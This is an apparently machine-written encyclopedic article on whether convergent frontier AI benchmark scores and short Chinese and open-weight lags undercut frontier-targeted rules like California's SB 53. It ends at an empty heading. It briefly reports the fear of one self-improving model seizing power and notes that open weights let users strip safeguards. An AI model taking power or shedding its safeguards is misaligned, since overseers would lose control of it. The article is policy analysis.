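# Convergence of frontier AI capabilities as an argument against regulating a few leading developers

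## The 2025 argument from clustered models

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that the leading AI models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and that this was good news. Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto. He was answering an old fear that one company's model would begin to improve itself, leave every other model behind, and give its owner (or the model itself) power over everyone else. If the leading developers stay roughly level, power stays dispersed.

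California and New York have passed rules that apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. Critics of such rules make the same observation, that other companies are close behind. Whether this weakens the case for the rules depends on several claims that people tend to conflate.

### What Sacks and Srinivasan claimed

According to Sacks, "Doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, predicted a rapid take-off. This is a short period in which AI improves itself so fast that its capability rises far beyond the earlier trend. He said the market looked different. Companies kept leapfrogging each other with new releases, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" if one of them had reached take-off. Models were specializing in areas such as coding or mathematics, and none was becoming best at everything. He counted five major American companies competing at the frontier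 but did not list them. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, named eight candidates. Sacks also expected a large role for open models, which he estimated gave 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost.

Sacks linked clustered models to dispersed power by quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who had written of "many models from many factions that have all converged on similar capabilities". Srinivasan concluded that we should expect a balance of power between various combinations of humans and AI, with no single dominant system. The passage also appears in his *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, where he adds that AI is "arguably" having a decentralizing effect because there are many AI companies, small teams can do more with the tools, and developers keep releasing good open models.

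Srinivasan's idea predates the 2025 benchmarks. He described a "polytheistic model" in a December 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, and expected a "war of the gods". So a balance of power, as he uses the phrase, means only that nobody dominates, and it need not be peaceful.

Srinivasan allowed that someone might overcome the limits he saw in current AI. Sacks wrote that the race was highly dynamic "so this could change", and he granted that the market might shrink to a few players after the investment boom. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* included Sacks' first caveat, but its main takeaway was that one model dominating all the others "now looks far-fetched". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed and reprinted Sacks' whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*,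 adding that GPT-5 pleased him but did not support the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian.

### Frontier models, open weights and the rules in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Laws need a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records as passed on 29 September 2025, uses training computation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the threshold for a frontier model as more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

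A model can be a frontier model in the everyday sense, based on its capabilities, without meeting the legal definition. The committee's examples of frontier models include R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.5 million, which paid for far fewer than the 10^26 operations the legal definition requires.

R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that its developer published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Ball (2025) explains in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* that anyone in the world can download, run and modify such a model for free, and that a malicious user can strip out the developer's safeguards. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests or cut a user off.

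A frontier-targeted rule puts duties on a few developers of the most capable models because those models may cause severe harm. SB 53 is a mild example that sets no safety standard a model must meet before release. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation.

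### Two arguments against frontier-targeted rules

Sacks named no statute in the August post, and he did not write there that frontier developers should go unregulated. Anyone who wants a regulatory argument from it has to supply some of the steps. One version, which might go by the name of the no-winner argument, runs like this:

1. The leading developers' best models perform at about the same level.
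2. If a developer were on its way to a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals and not merely to rank first, its models would be pulling away from the rest.
3. So no developer will gain a decisive lead.
4. Frontier-targeted rules rest on the fear that one will.
5. So the case for frontier-targeted rules weakens.

Sacks and Srinivasan both assert premise 1. Sacks's remark about leapfrogging supplies something like premise 2, but it supports a narrower claim than step 3. Leapfrogging is decent evidence that no company had reached take-off by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence that none ever will, and given his caveats, Sacks did not quite claim that. Neither man states premise 4, which is the only premise that connects the state of the market to the law. Without it, the argument is about forecasting and has no bearing on SB 53.

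The other version, the fast-follower argument, is about enforcement:

1. A frontier-targeted rule binds only the developers that a government can reach and that exceed the law's thresholds.
2. Other developers, above all in China, match the regulated firms' models within months, and many of them publish the weights.
3. Once the weights are public, anyone can use the capability without the safeguards that the rule demands.
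4. So the rule cannot hold the capability back for longer than those few months.
5. In the meantime the rule costs the regulated firms time and money that their competitors do not spend.
6. So the rule weakens the firms it covers and buys little safety.

This argument depends on how many months pass between the leading developer reaching a level of capability and a developer outside the law's reach matching it. If that lag is short, the argument holds even when one company is far ahead of its American rivals. In January 2025, Sacks put the American lead over China at three to six months, in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

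Ball's essay gives two reasons to expect short lags. The first is that the method behind OpenAI's o1, the "reasoning" model that R1 matched, was a fairly simple algorithm that good researchers elsewhere could find for themselves. Discovery, he writes, "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, because DeepSeek's base model often identified itself as an OpenAI product. The two reasons have different consequences for regulation. Independent discovery continues whatever the leader does, but a rule that slowed the leader would also slow any follower that had to wait for the leader's outputs.

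The strength of step 4 also depends on the rule, and it is strongest against a law meant to stop a capability from spreading. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a company can disclose its risk assessments whether or not a rival will soon catch up.

### Who drew the regulatory conclusion

The fast-follower argument is older than the August post. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 1047, which California's legislature debated in 2024, was a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A coalition opposing the bill argued, in a letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and face no regulation.

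R1 gave the argument a much larger audience. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers to report safety test results to the federal government. That duty ended when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, the law firm Davis Polk noted. A week after the repeal, Sacks wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to repeal the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Fortune (2025) disputed the part about China, which had recently adopted AI rules of its own. The Wall Street Journal's editorial *The DeepSeek AI Freakout* (2025) also said R1 vindicated the repeal, arguing in part that the public can inspect and test open models for itself. By the end of that January, Wheeler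 (2025) predicted that some people would seize on DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute came closest to stating the argument in full. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in April that China had caught up and that traditional containment strategies would not work. He asked Congress to override or pause nearly 1,000 state and local AI proposals. In an essay attached to the testimony, he criticized international schemes to limit frontier models because they would constrain Western countries while China raced ahead. This applies the fast-follower argument to frontier rules more or less explicitly. He objected to state regulation for a different reason, that it was a confusing patchwork of laws, few of which had anything to do with frontier models.

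The patchwork complaint also dominated the fight over a federal moratorium. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing laws aimed at AI models and systems for ten years, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Supporters argued, according to AI Frontiers, that differing state laws would burden companies with compliance work and that America would then fall behind China. The provision failed that July. When the idea returned in the autumn, the intellectual case for it again rested on the patchwork of state laws, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). A close race with China is part of the background to this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on the clustering of leading models.

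In the SB 53 debate, business groups used the same facts to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build models with capabilities similar to those of large developers. They concluded that the bill should regulate according to the model's risk, not the developer's size, and quoted the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, which had made the same point. They may not have been keen to see more companies regulated, since their letter also asked for lighter penalties and less disclosure. But the inference is sound, because if a small firm can build an equally dangerous model, one remedy is to cover that firm too.

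Legislators had also seen this problem. A draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July required the state's attorney general to propose a remedy if developers well behind the frontier were found to pose catastrophic risk. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) is a letter opposing the bill, sent twelve days after Sacks's post. Only one clause resembles the fast-follower argument, a warning that the bill could stifle frontier models in California while others kept developing them elsewhere. The rest of the letter is about vague definitions, premature audits and reporting deadlines.

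Few people drew the regulatory conclusion explicitly in 2025, and those who did mostly used the fast-follower argument. The no-winner argument, as a case against frontier-targeted rules, looks largely like a reconstruction, since neither the business groups' letters on SB 53 nor the main case for the moratorium relied on it. Sacks also kept to the fast-follower argument when he discussed regulation. Later in 2025, PC Gamer reported, he paired the "three to six months" figure with a call for fewer rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him returning to the theme in July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August 2025 he had treated close competition among American companies as the best case, which is in some tension with finding it "concerning" from a Chinese one.

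### Two meanings of "concentration-focused"

Part of the confusion comes from the term "concentration-focused." It can describe a rule that applies to only a few firms, as a frontier-targeted rule does. It can also describe a rule that tries to stop economic or political power from gathering in few hands, such as antitrust law or a merger ban. SB 53 is concentration-focused only in the first sense.

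Critics have used capability parity, the condition in which several developers' best models perform about equally well, to argue against both reporting duties and antitrust enforcement. The Wall Street Journal's editorial moved within a few paragraphs from opposing Biden's reporting duty to demanding that Republicans rethink their "antitrust obsessions". *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (Jamison, 2025) argued at length that the suits against the big technology companies assume that rivals cannot afford the data, computing power and scale needed to compete, and that DeepSeek had just shown otherwise.

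Parity is at least relevant in antitrust law, where it matters whether a market has real competitors, but it isn't conclusive. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, took DeepSeek's success as a sign that America's dominant firms had grown sluggish while shielded from competition. Her remedy, quoted by Brookings, was to "choose competition over national champions".

Sacks's August post belongs mostly to this second debate. The dystopia he thought most likely was one in which corporate and state power combined and companies' "Trust & Safety" work turned into government censorship. He valued having several strong companies because it makes that harder. A reader who shares this worry has a reason to care about competition policy. The post does not discuss the separate question of whether that reader should oppose a law on reporting safety incidents.

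## How close the leading developers' scores are

The no-winner argument assumes that the leading developers' best models perform about equally well. How true this is depends a good deal on the measure. In the best-known ranking by human votes, four American companies had nearly equal scores in March 2026, closer together than the leaders' scores had been a year earlier. The same companies' scores often differ more on harder tests, and the gaps can grow or shrink when the testers change the questions.

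### Arena votes and Elo ratings

Arena (formerly LMArena) is a website where people compare AI models without knowing which is which. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for one of the answers. From thousands of such votes Arena calculates an Elo rating for each model, a kind of score that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win, is

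1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%.

The table below shows ratings for each company's best model in March 2026, taken from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). The last column applies the formula to these ratings.

| Developer | Rating | Expected win rate of Anthropic's model |
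|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 72% |

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means its model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−22/400)), or about 53%, of comparisons between the two, a margin few users would notice. Even its 79-point lead over DeepSeek implies a win rate of only 61%.

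The leaders used to be further apart. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, which implies that voters preferred OpenAI's about 76% of the time. In the 2025 edition of the Index, the first and fourth models were still about 97 points apart, which implies that voters preferred the first about 64% of the time. So on this measure the clustering Sacks described was real, and it had tightened by the spring of 2026. If Meta was among the five American companies he counted, it had fallen well behind by then.

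Arena measures which answers people prefer, though, and they may prefer a wrong one. Stanford HAI cites work by Singh and colleagues, who found that the order, length and style of answers may sway votes regardless of accuracy. They also argued that developers can privately test several variants of a model, and that extra data from Arena-style comparisons improves results on tests derived from Arena. If several companies tune their models to the same voters' preferences, their ratings can converge faster than their abilities.

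Another problem is that most people's prompts are not very hard. When two models both answer a question well, people vote according to taste, and a model that is much better at difficult work gets little credit for it. Similarly, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that for most purposes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and he recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Those tasks also matter most for a decisive lead or a catastrophic misuse.

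### The 2.7% gap between the United States and China

The Index also reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower score, so the percentage seems to be calculated directly from the Elo ratings. The Index's comparison of closed and open-weight models fits this reading. It gives one 49-point gap as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another, which are the results of dividing by the lower rating and by the higher one.

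Such a percentage has no fixed meaning, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. For the same reason, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predicted win rate, but the American lead would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%. The ratio also makes large leads look small. By this method, a model rated 400 points above ByteDance's would be only 27% ahead, though it would win ten out of eleven comparisons.

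The 39-point gap is better expressed as a win rate of about 56%. That is still a narrow lead in voters' preferences, but it doesn't show how many months separate the two countries.

### How saturated tests compress differences

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid the problem of taste, but once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, no model has much room to score higher than another. Testers call such a test saturated. Stanford HAI gives the example of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. They were 1 point apart on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was also nearing saturation, with 15 models scoring between 87% and 91%.

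Easy questions can narrow the gap between models' scores, as a rough calculation with the physics test CritPt v2 shows. The test has 70 research-level questions, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models, leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models also solved all 30 easy questions, their scores on the full test would be 84% and 78%, and the gap would fall from 11 points to 6.

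Tests now saturate quickly, meaning that leading models soon score near the maximum. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. A second model with those scores would look equal to Astra even if their other abilities differed. Artificial Analysis has been replacing the tests in its composite, the Intelligence Index, for this reason. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the index launched in January 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in September because the test was saturated.

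### The same models on different tests

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Many of the tasks are long. In one test the model works through business projects with thousands of source files, and in another it must write a code change for a real open-source project that the project's maintainer would accept.

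Each new version changes the scale, so a score of 60 on one version is not equivalent to a 60 on another. But when the same two models appear in both versions, it is fair to compare the gap between them across versions.

A June 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index widened the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 4 points to about 10. On 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking, listed Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and Gemini at 57.2. After the revision, Opus 4.8 had 56 and Gemini, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), had 46.

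A September revision, by contrast, closed the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the old version, Artificial Analysis (2026), as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-6 Astra 5 points lower. Within days, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two models were level.

Another tie ended with version 5 of the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on 30 September. Four weeks later, on the new tests, Astra scored 57 and Argon scored 50.

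Harder tests don't always widen the gap between models' scores. They do change which strengths count, so whether two developers are "level" can depend on which tests a committee chooses. A gap of about 5 points on a composite score seems too small to be strong evidence for or against convergence.

Composite scores also hide large differences on particular kinds of work. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the research group Epoch AI's composite index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Anthropic's model solved 80.3% and OpenAI's solved 58.6%, which means Anthropic's failed about half as often.

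The way the Intelligence Index is calculated also makes a large lead look small. Its business-project test, AA-Briefcase, produces its own Elo ratings and counts for 15% of the total. Artificial Analysis converts those ratings by mapping a range of 2,000 Elo points onto the test's full scoring range. A 200-point lead, which means winning about three comparisons in four under Arena's formula, therefore adds only 1.5 points to the index.

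Even which model ranks first depends on the composite. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, despite weak software engineering. That benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law.

### From five companies to three

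The Intelligence Index can still show which developers are in the leading group at a given moment. The table gives scores for the best-ranked model of each large American developer in July and November 2026. The index changed between those months, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Developer | 17 July 2026 (version 4.1) | Mid-November 2026 (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
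| OpenAI | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 or lower | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 54 (Grok 4.5) | probably 50 or lower in late October |
| Meta | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 44 (Muse Wonder) |

These scores all come from Artificial Analysis. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the July scores; it lists every developer with a model above 50 and does not include Google. For November, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's score, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Google's. OpenAI's 62 is calculated from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and its successor gained 5 points. Meta's 44 comes from a November article on Muse Ember, a cheaper Meta model.

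SpaceXAI's place has to be inferred. When version 5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google was next with 50, so any Grok model in the ranking must have scored 50 or less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a result for Grok 4.7 only on AA-Briefcase, where Grok was slightly ahead of Google's new model.

By mid-November, the top three developers were within 4 points of each other, and Meta was 21 points behind the leader. The top three were close enough to support the claim that no developer stands alone at the top, but "five major American companies" no longer described the frontier.

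This group of three may not be permanent, though, and in the spring of 2026 it looked even smaller. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman argued that only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were spending it without success. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep trading the lead while their competitors had a very hard time catching up, but he cautioned against counting Google out.

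Results over the next few months counted against this forecast. In August, Grok 4.6 tied OpenAI's best model, 2 points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). In early September, Meta ranked third among developers and Google seventh. By the end of that month, Google was back in the top three with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points more than Google's previous model above the small, fast "Flash" class. Google briefly took first place in late October. This is the leapfrogging that Sacks described, and it is fairly strong evidence that a company can recover after falling behind on a public ranking, at least if it has Google's money and chips.

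Meta's fall from third place to 21 points behind is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the new tests and some from its rivals' new models. Its score of 44 is also for the ordinary version of Muse Wonder. In October, a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, had the best score on one of the nine tests, reasoning over long professional documents. Six models from five companies each led at least one of those tests, so Sacks's remark about specialization also remained true.

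The scores also depend on how much computation each model uses to answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Meta in November. Costs also differ widely among the leaders. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 per task and Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 at $6.44, so someone with a fixed budget might reasonably rank Google first.

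### Released and unreleased models

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers don't release everything they have. When Newman wrote his essay, Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model, Mythos, for general work, while other people could use it only for cybersecurity. A ranking of publicly available models could not reflect that advantage.

Public scores can miss a real lead or make one look more secure than it is, and the events of June and July 2026 give some idea of the size of the error. On 7 June the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were 1.2 points apart on the Intelligence Index. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and gave it a lead of nearly 5 points. Anthropic already had the model on 7 June, and Artificial Analysis tested it before the launch, so the public ranking on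 7 June understated Anthropic's position. But OpenAI was presumably working on a new model too, because in July it released GPT-5.6 and cut the lead to one point.

Fable 5's score partly reflects the answers of an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and when the safeguards flagged a question, Opus 4.8 could answer instead. This happened on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly scientific ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public. This matters particularly for rules that target frontier models, because the safeguards are meant to block dangerous uses, and a public score reveals least about a model's abilities in the areas they cover.

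The distinction between released and unreleased models is also becoming less clear. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, when Google was still offering it only to selected users.

Because developers choose when to release their models, leapfrogging in the rankings doesn't prove that their best models are close in capability. A company could keep a much stronger model to itself and release a slightly better one whenever a rival overtakes it. From outside, this would look the same as a close race in which every company releases its best work as soon as it is ready. The rankings contain no evidence that any company does this consistently, and companies have a commercial reason not to, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Still, a company might forgo that revenue if it could use the model to speed up its own research.

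## How many months Chinese and open-weight models trail

The fast-follower argument depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In 2026 most estimates put the lag between 4 and 8 months, but a different choice of tests can give six weeks or ten months.

### Two ways to count the months

Nearly all published estimates of the time lag are backward-looking. Testers take today's best follower, find when the leading models were last at that level, and count the months since. But the fast-follower argument depends on how long followers will take to match the leader's current capabilities, which nobody can measure in advance.

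The two figures are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some scale and gains a points a month, while the follower gains b points a month. Then:

backward-looking lag = G/a

forward-looking lag = G/b

If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 2 points a month, the follower is where the leader was 4 months ago. But if the follower gains only 1 point a month, it will need 8 months to reach the leader's current level. So when the leader is speeding up, published lags understate how long the follower will take to reach that level.

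The measured lag also depends on the date of the count, because developers release models in jumps. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, which implies a closed equivalent from about 1 September. By the same comparison, the lag was 52 days when Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, though neither model had changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) treated the 93 days as the time Moonshot had needed to catch up, which was shorter.

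### Chinese models and open-weight models

The best-known Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are also open-weight, so people often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as interchangeable. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Amazon's Ergo are American models with public weights. Epoch AI found similar lags for Chinese and open-weight models, which it called unsurprising because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

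Chinese models and open-weight models raise different problems for a regulator. A Chinese developer may be hard for California to regulate, but it keeps control of its model if the model is closed. When an American developer releases an open-weight model, the developer is subject to American law, but neither it nor the state can recall the weights. The fast-follower argument is strongest for models that are both Chinese and open-weight.

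### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise as models get better) for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best predict the models' actual scores. This lets readers compare the ratings of two models that weren't tested on all the same benchmarks.

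In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at 4 months and 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is small, and the earlier figure is an average over almost three years, so the comparison is only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

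The 4-month estimate also depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the ratings, and treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can pass this test. When Epoch required the open model's estimated rating to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to 6 months.

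Epoch found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When the data end, around December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The 4-month difference between the Chinese lag (7 months) and the open-weight lag (3 months) doesn't measure how far Chinese models trailed other open ones. Epoch used a different rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal if they were within 1 ECI point. The Chinese average is also raised by the long lags of 2023 and early 2024, when the best open models came from outside China. Since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, excluding non-Chinese models has barely changed the open-weight lag.

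Epoch says its estimates may understate the lag because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and because developers of closed models do not always release their best ones.

### CAISI's 8 months and DeepSeek's 2

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek reported, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then 8 months old (CAISI, 2026).

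CAISI's method comes from the scoring of school exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated capability and difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scaled the scores so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, the same scaling as in the Elo ratings used for Arena votes. To estimate the lag, it fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models and measured the time between them.

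GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1 and it succeeds 93% of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, and the two look nearly equal. On a hard task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 61% of the time.

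CAISI's raw scores follow this pattern fairly well:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
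| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own report did not include the last three tests. It could not have included PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick them for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably does not explain the gap. Both sets of scores can be correct, because DeepSeek's model had caught up on the tests DeepSeek chose but was far behind on several that it left out.

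CAISI's method is open to several objections. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue that measuring all historical models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Their point is general, but it bears on CAISI's trend lines, which put models from different years on one scale.

The weights are debatable too. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation, so a fifth of the weight fell on one benchmark where DeepSeek's model did badly. Unlike Epoch's index, CAISI's formula has no slope parameter, so it treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

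Critics can also question how CAISI ran the models. It used the same simple agent software and the same computing budgets for all of them, which is fair in one sense but may not show each model's best performance. For example, when CAISI later tested another Chinese model on mathematics, the scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended. DeepSeek's score on the hacking challenges was estimated from a subset of them, and outsiders can't check PortBench.

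These objections are good reasons to treat 8 months as approximate. It would take much stronger objections to support the 2-month figure, because DeepSeek's model scored only a little over half as high as GPT-5.5 on two hard tests from different makers and less than half as high on a third.

CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter, at about 6 months. It was for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The estimate may be lower than the 8 months for DeepSeek partly because CAISI did not include ARC-AGI-2 in its tests this time.

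CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic work, meaning long tasks carried out with software tools. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8, and 75% on SWE-Bench Verified against 87%. The two were level on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited it with matching Opus 4.8's agentic capabilities.

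### Public and private tests

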